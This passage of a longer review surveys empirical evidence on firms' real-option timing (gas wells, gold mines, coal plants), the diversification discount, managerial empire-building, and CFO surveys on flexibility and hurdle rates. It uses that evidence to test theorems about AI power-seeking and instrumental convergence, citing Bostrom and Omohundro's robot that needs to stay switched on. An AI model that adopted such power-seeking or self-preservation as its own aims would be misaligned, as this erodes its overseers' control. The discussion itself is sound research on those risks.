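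Lack of cash is harder to separate from option value in the economy as a whole. Using four decades of US company accounts, Stojanović and Bojović (2025) found in *Firm-level Uncertainty and Frictions* that investment falls further when uncertainty rises because firms' financial and real conditions interact. The firms that had been investing most also made the sharpest cuts, which suggests that much of the effect comes from decisions about whether to start new projects. One possible reason for the interaction is that a firm with little cash may be unable to fund another project if one fails. When such a firm delays, it is protecting its future options because it is short of money, so the delay is hard to attribute to only one of the two explanations.

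### Gas wells drilled too soon

A firm can respond correctly to a change in volatility and still invest at the wrong time. If volatility rises from 20% to 30%, the firm in the $100 million example should raise its target from 2 times the project's cost to about 2.8 times. A firm that raised its target from 1.2 to 1.7 times the cost would make about the same proportional increase, but it would build much too early at both levels of volatility.

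Researchers can measure how early companies drill in the Arkoma Woodford, a gas field in Oklahoma. A company that has drilled one well on a square mile there keeps the right to drill more for as long as the first well produces, which can be 20 to 40 years. Each new well costs about $4.8 million. The 2017 draft of *Real Option Exercise* covers 819 of these rights between 2005 and 2015.

The draft compares the value of each well when the company drilled it with the value of continuing to hold the right. On average, companies gained $1.25 million by drilling when the right was worth $2.60 million, so they gave up 52% of its value. Under other reasonable assumptions, the loss ranges from 32.5% to 76.2%. A firm with the $100 million project would lose the same 52% by building when the project was worth about $116 million instead of waiting until it was worth $200 million.

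The companies were 28.5% less likely to drill when the volatility of gas prices rose by one standard deviation, more than twice the effect in Vancouver. They also passed up some wells that would have covered their costs, and tended to drill only once a well's expected return reached 18% a year. That is a high hurdle rate by ordinary standards, but still lower than the option model requires.

The draft compares the 22 months that companies waited on average before drilling with the 240 months they could have waited. This makes them look hastier than they were, because the average covers only the 306 rights they used, and they still held the other 513 at the end of the period. This problem doesn't affect the estimate of a 52% loss, because a company that followed the option rule would not have drilled any well before its value reached the target.

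Each time a competitor drilled next door, a company became 29.8% more likely to drill. Fear of losing gas to the neighbour can't explain this haste, because the gas sits in such tight rock that one company's well doesn't drain another's land. The draft suggests that a neighbour's decision may be a sign that the rock is good, or that managers may feel pressure to show investors that their land is as good as the neighbour's. The published version of *Real Option Exercise* stresses the information in neighbours' decisions, and reports that these decisions explain drilling just as well as volatility does.

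If companies were learning about the rock, they may have known things that the researchers didn't, so the true loss could be smaller than 52%. *Strategic Learning and Corporate Investment*, another study of shale wells, suggests that firms in most industries have some incentive to wait and learn from a rival's project. A company that does this is using an option, but much of the option's value comes from the rival's well. A model that includes only the gas price could be badly wrong about when the company should stop waiting.

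Copper mining gives more favourable results. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* calculates the copper price at which Canadian mines should have added capacity and finds that their decisions fit it in both size and timing. This is good evidence for the theory, but it doesn't measure how much money firms lose by departing from the rule. As the $100 million example showed, a firm can be far from the ideal target without losing much.

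Marmer and Slade (2018), in *Investment and Uncertainty With Time to Build*, show that uncertainty can encourage investment when a project is large and takes a long time to build, so delay isn't always a sign of good option reasoning. Suppose a copper mine takes five years to complete. A company that waits for the price to rise before it starts will miss the first five years of high prices. If it starts now and the price collapses, it may be able to stop work and limit its loss. Bigger price swings can then be a reason to start. This doesn't excuse the Oklahoma companies, because a gas well takes only weeks to drill and complete.

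### Gold mines and their owners

The owner of a gold mine can close it when gold is cheap and reopen it later, and can use this option repeatedly. Moel and Tufano (1999), in *When are real options exercised?*, followed 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997. Between 1988 and 1993, gold fell from about $470 to $330 an ounce, and the share of usable mines that companies had closed for economic reasons rose from 4% to 16%. The price then recovered until late 1995, but few mines reopened. After allowing for costs and prices, a mine that was open one year had a 91.5% chance of being open the next, compared with 16% for a mine that was closed.

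Option theory predicts this slowness if closing and reopening cost money. But managers who dislike change would be slow too, and Moel and Tufano acknowledge that the model can represent any such reluctance as an extra closing cost. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the costs are real. Neither of the two measures of closing costs they tried was clearly related to what companies did, though they suspect the measures were poor.

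Volatility provides a better test. Higher volatility would make a manager who valued the option slower to close an open mine, but it would not affect one who recalculated the mine's value every year and closed it whenever that value was negative. Open mines were more likely to stay open when volatility was higher, as option theory predicts, but the effect was small. A rise of one standard deviation increased the chance from 91.5% to 94%. Volatility had no clear effect on closed mines, but companies reopened only ten for economic reasons, which is too few to support much of a conclusion.

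Moel and Tufano also used the records up to 1996 to forecast which mines would be open in 1997. The option model's forecasts were correct for 91% of the mines, compared with 72% for assuming that nothing would change. The model predicted 78% of the changes, and its forecasts were substantially worse without volatility or detailed costs. This is fairly strong evidence that the model is useful for prediction, though it doesn't prove that managers' reasoning follows the model.

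Some companies may never have intended to reopen their closed mines. In the United States, declaring a mine abandoned apparently obliges its owner to clean up the site, so a company has a reason to call it "closed" instead. Moel and Tufano got similar results when they excluded 46 mines that had produced nothing for at least two years. Still, a firm that seems to be keeping an option open may only be delaying cleanup costs.

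Their most surprising finding is that a mine was more likely to stay open if its owner's other mines were cheap to run. An option model normally treats each mine separately, so the costs of one mine shouldn't affect whether its owner closes another. In one version of the analysis, an open mine had a 65% chance of staying open if its owner had several mines, but only 37% if it was the owner's only mine. These patterns were weaker after allowing for lasting differences between companies.

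Mines in the same state or province influenced each other no more than mines farther away did. This is evidence against an innocent explanation, that nearby mines depend on each other because they share a processing plant. Moel and Tufano suspect that head offices judge their mines by the whole group's performance, and they note that managers may find it easier to tolerate a mine that loses money when the company is profitable.

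An opposite reading is also possible. A company with one mine has no other gold profits to cover its losses, so it may have to close a mine that would be worth keeping open until the price recovered. A company with several mines can afford to wait. The records show that the two kinds of company behave differently, but not which is making the mistake. This matters for the comparison with the theorems because, on paper, the option belongs to the mine, while the decision to use it depends on the whole firm's finances and internal politics.

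### Buying out a partner

Companies sometimes enter a new market through a joint venture, a business owned with a partner. The venture is a growth option, which one partner can exercise by buying out the other if the market does well. In *Joint Ventures and the Option to Expand and Acquire* (1991), Kogut tested this idea on 92 manufacturing ventures. Buyouts became more likely when the market grew faster than expected, but unexpectedly weak sales didn't make the partners more likely to dissolve the venture.

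We would expect this lopsided pattern if the option costs little to keep, but also if partners were unwilling to end a failing venture. Market growth may also give the buyer more cash or make borrowing easier, so a buyout after good news may not result from an option calculation.

Establishing whether firms profit from holding such options is harder still. Firms choose their ventures, and a well-managed firm may both hold more options and earn more for other reasons. *Expansion of Foreign Subsidiaries by Multinational Corporations* lists Reuer and Leiblein (2000) among several tests of whether multinationals gain flexibility, higher performance or lower risk. It points out that this research concentrated on the option to switch operations between countries and ignored the option to grow within each one. Because the value of one option depends on which others a firm holds, a test of switching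 alone can't show whether the whole collection is profitable.

### Coal plants and a disputed rule

Recent research has turned to uncertainty that governments create. *Providing Certainty* (2026) cites a growing set of studies in which firms invest more when they are surer about taxes, trade or environmental policy. One of the most detailed is *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity*, which Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang circulated in 2022 and published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025. It concerns a US rule limiting mercury and other toxic pollution from power plants. Owners of coal plants had to decide whether to install pollution controls or close, without knowing whether the government would enforce the rule. By the paper's estimates, the chance they gave to enforcement fell as low as 43%.

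Suppose a plant will earn $14 million over its remaining life and the controls cost $10 million. If the government enforces the rule, a plant without controls must close immediately. An owner who has to choose before knowing whether the government will enforce it gains $4 million by installing the controls, or about $8 million on average by going without them. An owner who knew in advance would install them only if necessary and would gain about $9.7 million on average, so knowing early is worth about $1.7 million.

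Gowrisankaran and colleagues estimate that settling the question early would have raised the industry's total profits by $1.39 billion and the cost of pollution by between $0.65 billion and $1.78 billion. They calculate that pollution would have fallen if plants had been unlikely to close, which suggests that early certainty would have kept some plants running. Uncertainty doesn't always preserve a firm's options, because an owner who puts off an irreversible purchase may end up closing the plant permanently.

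Gowrisankaran and colleagues inferred the 43% figure from the owners' decisions. They built a model in which owners choose the most profitable course given their beliefs and the likely behaviour of rivals, then found the beliefs that best fitted what the owners did. This allows them to estimate what would have happened under a different policy, which they couldn't do by comparing dates. But the estimates depend on owners responding to uncertainty as they do in the model. If some owners delayed out of caution or because they couldn't raise the money, the researchers would mistake the delay for doubts about enforcement.

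## Diversification records: who gains when firms spread out?

A firm that enters a second industry may be able to do things it couldn't do before. From outside, this looks like an agent moving towards a larger set of reachable states, but nobody can tell the managers' aims from a list of business lines. Most researchers have therefore asked whether the firm is worth more or less than its businesses would be separately, which share prices can help to answer.

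### Pricing a firm against its parts

Suppose a company sells $300 million of plastics and $100 million of software a year. The typical company that makes only plastics is worth 1 times its annual sales, and the typical software company is worth 3 times. At those multiples, each division would be worth $300 million on its own, for a total of $600 million. If the company's shares and debt are worth only $520 million, the company is worth about 13% less than its divisions would be separately, a gap called the diversification discount.

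The standard version of the calculation comes from Berger and Ofek (1995), in *Diversifications Effect on Firm Value*. They define a firm's excess value as:

ln( V / (sales₁ × m₁ + sales₂ × m₂ + …) )

Here V is the value of the firm's shares plus its debt, and each *m* is the median ratio of value to sales among single-business firms in that division's industry. For the plastics and software company, this gives ln(520/600), or −0.143. Researchers usually quote the logarithm as if it were a percentage, which is a good approximation when the gap is small.

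Berger and Ofek put the average loss in firm value from diversification at 13% to 15% between 1986 and 1991, with a smaller loss when the divisions were in related industries. They traced part of the loss to firms that invested too much or used the profits of strong divisions to support weak ones. Lang and Stulz (1994), in *Tobin's q, Corporate Diversification, and Firm Performance*, reached a similar result using Tobin's q, which is roughly what investors will pay for each dollar of assets on a firm's books. Diversified firms had a lower q than comparable portfolios of single-business firms throughout the 1980s.

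In *Does Corporate Diversification Destroy Value?*, Graham, Lemmon and Wolf calculate that, by the standard methods, diversified firms trading at a discount had lost over $800 billion of value in 1995. If that were right, breaking up conglomerates should have been one of the most profitable investments available.

### Weak firms are the ones that diversify

Lang and Stulz had noticed that firms that chose to diversify were already poor performers. Campa and Kedia (1999), in *Explaining the Diversification Discount*, examined this using records of 4,152 US firms from 1978 to 1996. Firms that later moved from one business to several were valued at a median discount of 7% while they still had only one. The median discount was 17% for firms that went on to diversify more than once. Campa and Kedia also plotted firm values for ten years before and after diversification and found no sharp drop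 when it happened, only a weak downward trend around that time.

A firm whose technology has become obsolete is worth less than its competitors, and it also has more reason to diversify, because its old business offers so little. Suppose it is worth 7% less than its peers before it diversifies and 11% less afterwards. Researchers using the standard method would attribute the full 11% to diversification, although the gap grew by only four percentage points, and the decline of the old business may explain some of that increase.

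One of Campa and Kedia's remedies was to compare each firm with itself over time. With this method, the discount among firms that diversified fell from about 13% to 4%, which was not statistically different from zero. When they valued divisions by assets instead of sales, it fell from about 10% to 5%, which was still statistically significant. In the published version, *Explaining the Diversification Discount* (2002), the discount shrank under all three of their methods and sometimes turned into a premium.

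Acquisitions create a similar illusion. Suppose a firm worth $100 million, in line with its peers, pays $40 million for a struggling business that would be worth $50 million at typical prices for its industry. The combined firm is worth $140 million and the basket of comparable firms is worth $150 million, so a 7% discount appears even though no value has been lost. Villalonga (2004) reports in *Diversification Discount or Premium?* that Graham and colleagues found this effect accounts for half or more of the discount.

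*Does diversification destroy value?*, a different paper with almost the same title, responds to the selection argument by examining changes that managers didn't choose. If software companies everywhere start investing heavily and plastics companies don't, a firm that owns one of each becomes more diverse without its managers deciding anything. When such outside shifts made a firm's businesses less alike, its value fell. This is good evidence that very different divisions can harm each other, probably because head office moves money between them badly. But the evidence comes from firms that were already diversified, so it doesn't show whether the average firm loses value by entering a new business.

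### What counts as a business?

All these studies relied on the segments companies describe in their annual reports. Before 1997, US accounting rules required separate figures only for segments that made up at least 10% of a firm's sales, assets or profits, and managers had considerable freedom in grouping the firm's activities into segments.

Villalonga replaced the segments that firms reported with confidential US census records of individual workplaces between 1989 and 1996. The average firm reported 1.7 segments but operated in 7.9 industries according to the census, and at least one firm operated in 133. The share of firms classed as diversified was 36% based on their reports and 79% based on the census.

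The result also reversed. For the same firms in the same years, diversified firms' q was 0.18 below the benchmark when Villalonga used reported segments and 0.28 above it when she used the census. Both differences are large relative to the sample's average q of about 1.8.

Villalonga offers two explanations and thinks both probably apply. Reported segments often combine related activities, so segment data mostly identify firms with unrelated businesses as diversified, and perhaps only unrelated diversification lowers value. Managers may also group activities in ways that make their firms look like poor performers in the industries they report. Among firms that reported a single segment but actually ran several businesses, 81% gave an industry that didn't match their largest business even in the broadest terms.

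The census method has its own weakness. So few firms have only one business that Villalonga had to compare about three-quarters of the business units with averages for broad groups of industries. Where she also had narrower averages, the two were close. When she looked only at purely manufacturing firms, however, the premium was no longer statistically significant.

### Old companies compared with young ones

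The simplest and most damaging criticism of the standard method is that it can mistake an effect of firm size for a diversification discount. Hund, Monk and Tice (2024), in *The Berger–Ofek Diversification Discount Is Just Poor Firm Matching*, point out that investors pay less per dollar of sales for large firms than for small ones, whether or not the firms are diversified. In their example, a firm with $400 million in sales is typically worth 1.60 times its sales, and a firm with $200 million is worth 1.78 times. A firm with two equal divisions and $400 million in total sales would therefore be worth $640 million, while two separate firms with $200 million in sales each would be worth $712 million together. That is a discount of 10.7% by the standard formula, and a firm with one business and the same total sales would show the same discount.

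In US records from 1977 to 2016, diversified firms had about 15 times the sales of the firms they were matched with and were 3.5 times as old. Hund and colleagues reproduced the usual discount of about 11%, then ran a placebo test in which they replaced each diversified firm with a single-business firm of similar size and compared it with a basket of smaller ones. The replacements showed a discount of 10.6%, against 15.2% for the real diversified firms, and above $250 million in sales the two discounts were statistically indistinguishable. Hund and colleagues also shifted the benchmark firms' industry codes, so that the prices came from the wrong industries, and still found a discount of about 11%.

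When they matched firms by sales and age instead, diversified firms sold at a premium, which became insignificant after they adjusted for other characteristics. They then used daily share returns to set the weight for each kind of match. Matches by sales and age got about two-thirds of the weight, and matches by industry got one-third. With these weights, diversified and single-business firms had almost the same value.

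Hund and colleagues ignore industry altogether in their main match, which goes too far. A company that is half retail and half technology might be compared with a large retailer, and retailers sell for low multiples of sales. They accept that this explains part of the premium they find, which was about 4% for firms whose businesses were all related and 10% for the rest. But their comparison is the better guide to what a break-up could achieve. Splitting a sixty-year-old company produces two smaller companies that are no longer young, so if investors pay extra for small firms because they might grow quickly, they have little reason to pay extra for these.

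The critics disagree about the cause of the discount. In a separate study, Villalonga (2004) matched diversifying firms with single-business firms that resembled them in many respects, and the discount disappeared. Hund and colleagues repeated the matching on a much larger sample, and the discount hardly changed. They conclude that the problem lies more in how researchers calculate the discount than in which firms choose to diversify.

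The way researchers measure debt can also create an apparent discount. They usually count debt at the amount owed rather than its market value. The earlier merger of two indebted firms moved $3 million of expected value from shareholders to lenders without changing the total. Under the standard method, which adds the value of the shares to the $20 million owed, the firms would be worth $30 million before the merger and $27 million after, an apparent loss of 10%. Hund and colleagues credit Mansi and Reeb (2002) with work on this problem.

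Research outside the United States does not yet account for these objections. In *Capital Market Conditions and the Value of Corporate Diversification for Japanese Firms*, Ushijima and Sasaki (2025) applied Berger and Ofek's method to Japanese companies from 2000 to 2019 and found an average discount of 8.3%. A significant discount remained after they controlled for lasting differences between firms. They also adjusted for size, but Hund and colleagues argue that such an adjustment can't correct for badly matched comparison firms.

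The newest US estimate is therefore close to zero, and there is no longer good evidence that the average diversified firm destroys value. But that average could combine firms whose owners gained from diversification with firms whose managers gained at the owners' expense.

### Managers who protect their jobs and their reach

Suppose a merger would cost shareholders $10 million but make the chief executive's job safer, which the chief executive values at $1 million. A chief executive who owns 1% of the shares would lose $100,000 on them and come out $900,000 ahead. One who owns 20% would lose $2 million on them and should call the merger off. An outside shareholder with 20% would also lose $2 million, and so has reason to object.

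If managers diversify to protect themselves, they should do it more in firms where nobody owns a large block of shares. Amihud and Lev's *Risk Reduction as a Managerial Motive for Conglomerate Mergers* (1981) found that US companies without a large shareholder made more conglomerate acquisitions and had more diversified operations than companies with one.

Lane, Cannella and Lubatkin (1998), in *Agency Problems as Antecedents to Unrelated Mergers and Diversification*, reexamined that evidence and added newer data. They found little sign that ownership mattered, and warned strategy researchers against assuming that unmonitored managers will work against shareholders. Amihud and Lev defended their conclusion in 1999. It had some support from Denis, Denis and Sarin (1997), who found in *Agency Problems, Equity Ownership, and Corporate Diversification* that firms were less diversified when managers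 or large outside shareholders owned more of the stock.

Ownership is a poor test on its own, because it depends on a firm's history. A founder who still holds 30% of the shares often runs a young company with one product. A company with thousands of small shareholders is usually old and large, and has had decades to add businesses. The link between ownership and diversification could come partly from age and size, the same characteristics that distort the diversification discount.

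Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, was more concerned with managers who want to run a bigger firm. Free cash flow is the money left over after a firm has funded every project worth funding. Owners want it paid out, but managers gain pay and influence from growth and may prefer to spend it. Jensen's main example was the oil industry after prices rose in the 1970s. Mobil bought the owner of the Montgomery Ward department stores, and Exxon bought Reliance Electric, an industrial equipment maker. Jensen counted such purchases among the least successful of the decade.

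Berger and Ofek's finding that overinvestment contributed to the discount is consistent with this account but doesn't establish it, since managers can also overinvest out of optimism. The shrinking of the discount doesn't rule out self-interested managers either. Campa and Kedia observe that a firm whose manager pursues private benefits will sell at a discount even before it diversifies. Comparing the firm with itself over time removes that part of the discount, so the remainder reflects the harm done by the new businesses but not the harm the manager was already doing.

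This makes growing firms hard to use as evidence about optimal agents because, as with the CoinRun agent, the same behaviour can fit two different goals. A firm that keeps adding businesses may be increasing its value to shareholders, which is its official goal, or making its managers safer and more important. The two goals conflict only when growth costs the owners money, and the dispute over the discount shows how hard those cases are to identify.

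Diversification that serves managers' own interests isn't evidence against the power-seeking theorems either. A manager who builds an empire may be seeking security and influence because they are useful for almost any purpose, in which case the theorems would describe the manager better than the firm.

### Depending less on outsiders

Pfeffer and Salancik's *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) starts from an organization's need to survive instead of its pursuit of profit. An organization depends on any outside party, such as a dominant customer, a supplier or a government agency, that controls something it can't do without. It can reduce that dependence by absorbing the other party, or by diversifying so that no single relationship is critical.

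Suppose a parts maker has $100 million in sales, $80 million of them to one carmaker, and will fail if it loses more than half its revenue. The carmaker can demand a painful price cut, since the parts maker wouldn't survive losing its business. If the parts maker adds a $100 million business in another industry, losing the carmaker would leave it with $120 million out of $200 million. It could then survive refusing the price cut, so it can expect better terms even if it never loses the customer.

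This explanation for diversification is the closest of the usual ones to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. A hospital, a charity and an oil company have very different purposes, but none of them wants to depend entirely on one outsider. The explanation is also hard to distinguish from the managerial one. The second business that frees the parts maker from the carmaker also protects its chief executive's job, so an observer would see the same purchase whichever was the motive.

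Studies of mergers suggest that firms that want independence can't always get it. In *Power Imbalance, Mutual Dependence, and Constraint Absorption*, Casciaro and Piskorski (2005) found that mergers were more likely between industries that depended on each other, but less likely when only one side depended on the other. The stronger party has little reason to give up its advantage, so the firms with the strongest motive to absorb a partner are often the least able to do so. A parts maker that depends on a carmaker may find it easier to enter an unrelated industry, since it doesn't need the carmaker's consent, but it still has to find the money.

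### Options and money from inside the firm

Diversification could also benefit owners by giving the firm growth options that shareholders can't create by holding shares in separate firms. In the thesis *The Value of Corporate Diversification*, Velasco González (2014) tested this on US firms from 1998 to 2010.

One study found a U-shaped relationship between diversification and growth options. Firms that had diversified a little had mostly been using options they already held, just as drilling a lease uses up the option to drill. In firms that had diversified further, the combination of businesses created new options. These options accounted for part of diversification's effect on value.

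Velasco González also built an index of how firms diversified, ranging from those that entered a new business with a single full-scale investment to those that made small investments they could follow up later. The closer a firm was to the second pattern, the more value its diversification created. The index fits option theory better than a simple count of businesses, because a small first step leaves most of the decision for later. But a firm's growth options don't appear in its accounts, so researchers infer them from other figures, often including its market value. If investors become enthusiastic about a firm for an unrelated reason, its apparent options and its value can rise together.

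There is better evidence that diversified firms benefit from being able to fund themselves. Suppose one division has a project that costs $10 million and is worth $12 million, and another division has $10 million to spare. The spare cash adds nothing in a normal year, because a bank would fund the project anyway, but it adds $2 million in a year when banks stop lending.

A firm could benefit from diversification in every credit crisis and still lose by it overall, because head office may waste the spare cash in normal years. If credit is tight one year in ten and the cash gains the firm $2 million that year, wasting $500,000 on weak projects in each of the other nine years leaves the firm $2.5 million worse off over the decade. Wasting only $100,000 a year leaves it $1.1 million better off.

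Kuppuswamy and Villalonga (2016) found that diversified US firms gained value relative to single-business firms during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, when outside money was hard to raise. Hund and colleagues confirm that the value of diversification rose during the crisis, on both the standard measure and their own. But the standard measure was highest between 1998 and 2000, when investors were funding internet companies freely. Their measure was lowest in those years and highest at the worst of the recession, as it should be if diversification is worth more when outside money is scarce.

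Ushijima and Sasaki ran a more detailed test on Japanese data. They combined eight economic indicators, such as lending rates and bankruptcies, into an index of how hard it was for companies to raise money. When the index rose by one standard deviation, the average discount shrank from 8.3% to 2.8%. The effect was stronger for firms whose divisions tended to have good and bad years at different times, as one would expect if divisions were covering for each other. Older firms, larger firms and firms with a close relationship to a bank also held their value better in difficult periods, but the effect of diversification remained after Ushijima and Sasaki allowed for these differences.

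Diversification helped most in firms at greater risk of bankruptcy, and the benefit did not clearly depend on how heavily a firm invested. So the main benefit of the internal money seems to be that the firm can keep paying its lenders, suppliers and staff, rather than seize opportunities its rivals have to pass up. This is closer to Omohundro's chess robot, which needs to stay switched on, than to an agent collecting resources for later use. It also means some of the gain goes to people other than the shareholders.

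### Firms that choose to shrink

Firms often give up businesses, which they would rarely do if more businesses generally meant more options worth having. In Campa and Kedia's sample, 353 firms only ever reduced the number of businesses they reported, 227 only ever increased it, and 459 did both. These figures overstate how often firms really entered or left businesses, since Villalonga cites evidence that about a quarter of such changes come from reporting alone. Even so, firms that only reduced the number outnumbered those that only increased it by more than three to two.

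Campa and Kedia think firms often narrow their range of businesses because one has begun to do unusually well and deserves all the attention. The firms that refocused had gained slightly in value in the years beforehand. Firms may also keep a poor combination of businesses for a long time before acting, which Campa and Kedia compare to the delays in Dixit and Pindyck's models of irreversible investment.

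Self-interested managers would also be slow to narrow the firm, and there are signs that many do so only when forced to. Denis and colleagues found that reductions in diversification tended to accompany takeover threats, financial distress and changes of management. Berger and Ofek (1994), in *Bustup Takeover of Value-Destroying Diversified Firms*, argue that internal controls had failed to stop managers from destroying value, so outsiders could profit by buying conglomerates and selling the pieces.

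Honeywell, an American industrial group, is a recent example. In November 2024 the activist fund Elliott Investment Management disclosed a stake of more than $5 billion and called for Honeywell to separate its aerospace and automation businesses. In February 2025 Honeywell announced that it would do so and would also go ahead with an earlier plan to spin off its advanced materials business, creating three companies in all. Its stated reasons were that each company would have a simpler strategy and could direct its money to its own opportunities. The materials business became a separate company, Solstice Advanced Materials, in October 2025.

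These reasons concern control and attention, and they treat a wide range of businesses as a burden. They are also what any company would say in public after a large shareholder had demanded a split. The sequence of events fits the view that managers give up businesses when owners push hard enough, but it fits equally well the view that Elliott persuaded Honeywell's managers that a split was right. According to IB Interview Questions, a training site for bankers that uses Honeywell as its current example of a conglomerate discount, a separation can typically eliminate only 40% to 60% of head-office costs, and the new companies have to bear the rest.

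How a firm sheds a business matters for the comparison with the theorems. Selling a division brings in cash, which the firm can use for almost anything, so it may end up with more options than before. In a spin-off, the firm gives shares in the division to its own shareholders. It can no longer run that business, close it or draw on its profits, and it may receive little or nothing in exchange.

Shareholders, by contrast, gain options from the spin-off. They can keep both shares, which leaves them roughly where they were apart from anything the businesses gained by sharing resources and cash, or they can now sell one and keep the other. Merton's result about the value of separate options applies to them, not to the company. A general tendency to keep options open would therefore count against the spin-off if the agent is the company, and in favour of it if the agent is the shareholders.

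## Surveys and case studies: horizons and the cost of control

Share prices and lists of business lines don't show what managers had in mind, so researchers have also asked them. Managers can misremember or flatter themselves, but surveys and case studies are still the best way to check three assumptions about the decision-maker. Some of the power-seeking theorems assume unlimited patience. In their basic examples, the agent keeps its options without paying for upkeep. They also assume a single decision-maker that carries out its own plan. The simplest option models don't need unlimited patience, but they also assume free upkeep and a firm that acts as planned.

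### How many firms say they use real options

The best-known survey is in Graham and Harvey's *The theory and practice of corporate finance* (2001). They sent nearly 100 questions to the chief financial officers (CFOs) of about 4,400 US firms, and 392 (about 9%) replied. More than a quarter of those who replied said they always or almost always used real options to evaluate projects. Block's *Are "Real Options" Actually Used in the Real World?* (2007) surveyed large US firms specifically about real options and found that only 14% of those that replied used them.

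*Management views on real options in capital budgeting* (Saadi, Baker and Dutta, 2011) put the share at 17% in Canada. *The Use of Real Options Theory in Scandinavia's Largest Companies* (Horn, Kjærland and colleagues, 2015) put it at 6% in Norway, Denmark and Sweden, based on a survey of CFOs in 2012 and 2013.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Firms using real options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham and Harvey, United States | 392 | 9% | 27% |
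| Block, United States | 279 | 27% | 14% |
| Saadi and colleagues, Canada | 214 | 28% | 17% |
| Horn and colleagues, Scandinavia | 384 | 33% | 6% |

The highest figure comes from the survey with the lowest response rate, but this is more likely because the CFOs understood "real options" loosely than because firms that used them were more likely to reply. If only 10% of firms used real options, they would have to be more than three times as likely to reply as other firms to make up 27% of the replies, which is hard to believe of a long questionnaire mostly about other subjects. Graham and Harvey call the figure surprising in a later summary, *How Do CFOs Make Capital Budgeting and Capital Structure Decisions?*, and suspect that most of these firms used real options to think about strategy, not to calculate a value.

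The Scandinavian firms were also much smaller than Block's and spent less on research. Among the largest quarter, 11% used real options, and the share reached 24% in the energy industry. Energy companies make large investments that are hard to reverse, so they have more to gain from the method.

In a 2000 survey of 451 executives by the consulting firm Bain, only 9% used real options, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. That year, 32% of users gave the method up, compared with an average of 11% for all the management tools in the survey. Its use has since grown, according to *Presidential Address* (Graham, 2022), which compares surveys from 2019 and 2020 with the one from 2001. But net present value and the internal rate of return (the yearly return a project is expected to earn) remain the most popular methods among large US firms.

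Many managers don't use real options analysis because they don't know about it. In a Scandinavian survey, 70% of CFOs said they were unfamiliar with the method. One CFO looked it up after receiving the questionnaire and decided it would suit the company very well. Of those who knew the method but didn't use it, 58% said it required too much sophistication.

### Using options without the formula

Managers can act on the logic of options without calculating anything. Driouchi and Bennett (2012), in *Real Options in Management and Organizational Strategy*, distinguish real options valuation, which calculates the value of flexibility, from real options reasoning, which is planning in stages and leaving room to change course. Seven of the Scandinavian companies that did not formally use real options said they used them as a way of thinking. Triantis and Borison (2001), in *Real Options: State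 of the Practice*, interviewed 39 people at 34 companies that did use the method, and found that some of these companies also used it mainly as a way of thinking.

A simple rule can also come close to the right answer by accident. In the earlier example of a $100 million project, the best time to invest was when the first year's income would be 8% of the cost. A manager who has never heard of real options but insists on a first-year return of 8% will invest at exactly the right time. If volatility doubled from 20% to 40% and the manager kept the 8% rule, the firm would lose only about 14% of the option's value. Graham and Harvey make a similar point about the payback rule, under which managers judge a project only by how soon it will earn back its cost. When a project is very uncertain, this rule often gives answers similar to those of an option model, though finance textbooks have criticized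 it for decades.

So we can't tell from the surveys how many firms behave as they should under option theory. A firm may have the right hurdle rate for the wrong reason, or calculate an option's value and then ignore it. A more informative test is whether firms change their rules when the theory implies they should.

Executives sometimes mention their firms' hurdle rates on calls with investors. For *Corporate Discount Rates* (2025), Gormsen and Huber and a team of assistants read 74,000 paragraphs from transcripts of these calls between 2002 and 2021. When risk increased, hurdle rates rose more at firms whose assets were hard to resell or reuse, as option theory predicts. This is better evidence of option reasoning than a CFO's answer about methods, though the larger rise could also reflect lenders becoming more cautious about such firms in risky times.

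### What managers say about flexibility

CFOs care much more about flexibility than about option formulas. Graham asked them what affects how much their firms borrow. Financial flexibility, largely the ability to raise or spend money when needed, was important or very important to 87% of large firms and 78% of small ones, up from about 60% for both in 2001.

Firms want flexibility for different reasons. Among large firms that valued it, 68% wanted to be able to pursue investment opportunities and 53% wanted to avoid financial distress in a downturn. Small firms mentioned distress more often (66%) than opportunities (52%). We would expect something like this from Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, because spare borrowing power is useful both to a firm that wants to grow and to one that wants to survive.

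A CFO can call flexibility important without giving anything up, but keeping it usually costs the firm money. A firm that borrows less to stay flexible pays more tax, because interest is deductible. The share of large firms that considered the tax savings from interest important fell from 60% in 2001 to 24% in the newer survey. Tax rates had also fallen, so firms had less to lose by ignoring those savings. Graham also cites work with colleagues showing that flexibility in finance, investment and working arrangements helped firms get through the COVID crisis.

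Graham suggests that managers value flexibility because they can't work out the best plan. In a complicated, fast-changing world, they may do better to make small improvements, stick with simple rules that have worked so far, and keep their options open. These managers keep options because they don't know what is coming, as in real-options theory, rather than because they already have a favourite outcome, as in the theorems.

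### How patient are firms?

The average hurdle rate in Gormsen and Huber's records is 15.7%, while firms' average estimate of their own cost of capital, the return that their lenders and shareholders require, is 8.4%. In a typical example, the software company Intuit told investors in 2014 that it required a 15% return and that its cost of capital was 9% to 9.5%.

Much of this gap comes from how firms account for overhead. A new shop, for example, creates work for the head office, but many firms leave that cost out of their forecasts and raise the hurdle rate to compensate. Among firms that Gormsen and Huber could tell had counted all their overhead, the average hurdle rate was 11.5%, about three points above the cost of capital. This matches the average gap they report in their latest summary, *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (2025).

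A hurdle rate r corresponds to a discount factor of 1/(1 + r) in the theorems. At 11.5%, the factor is 1/1.115, or about 0.90. A reward ten years away is discounted by this factor raised to the tenth power.

| Yearly rate | Discount factor (γ) | Value today of $1 million in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4%, average cost of capital | 0.92 | $446,000 |
| 11.5%, average hurdle rate with all overhead counted | 0.90 | $337,000 |
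| 15.7%, average hurdle rate overall | 0.86 | $233,000 |

Suppose a firm can spend $1 million on research that will bring in $3 million on average in ten years. The research is worth $1.34 million today if the firm discounts at its cost of capital, so the firm should do it. At a hurdle rate of 11.5% it is worth $1.01 million, barely more than it costs, and at 15.7% it is worth only $700,000. Firms with high hurdle rates will therefore turn down many growth options that take a long time to pay off.

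This is evidence that firms are not extremely patient. In the earlier example of two paths, if the path with more options started ten years late, it would be best for only about 22% of goals at a hurdle rate of 11.5%, even with no upkeep. With unlimited patience, it would still be best for 67%.

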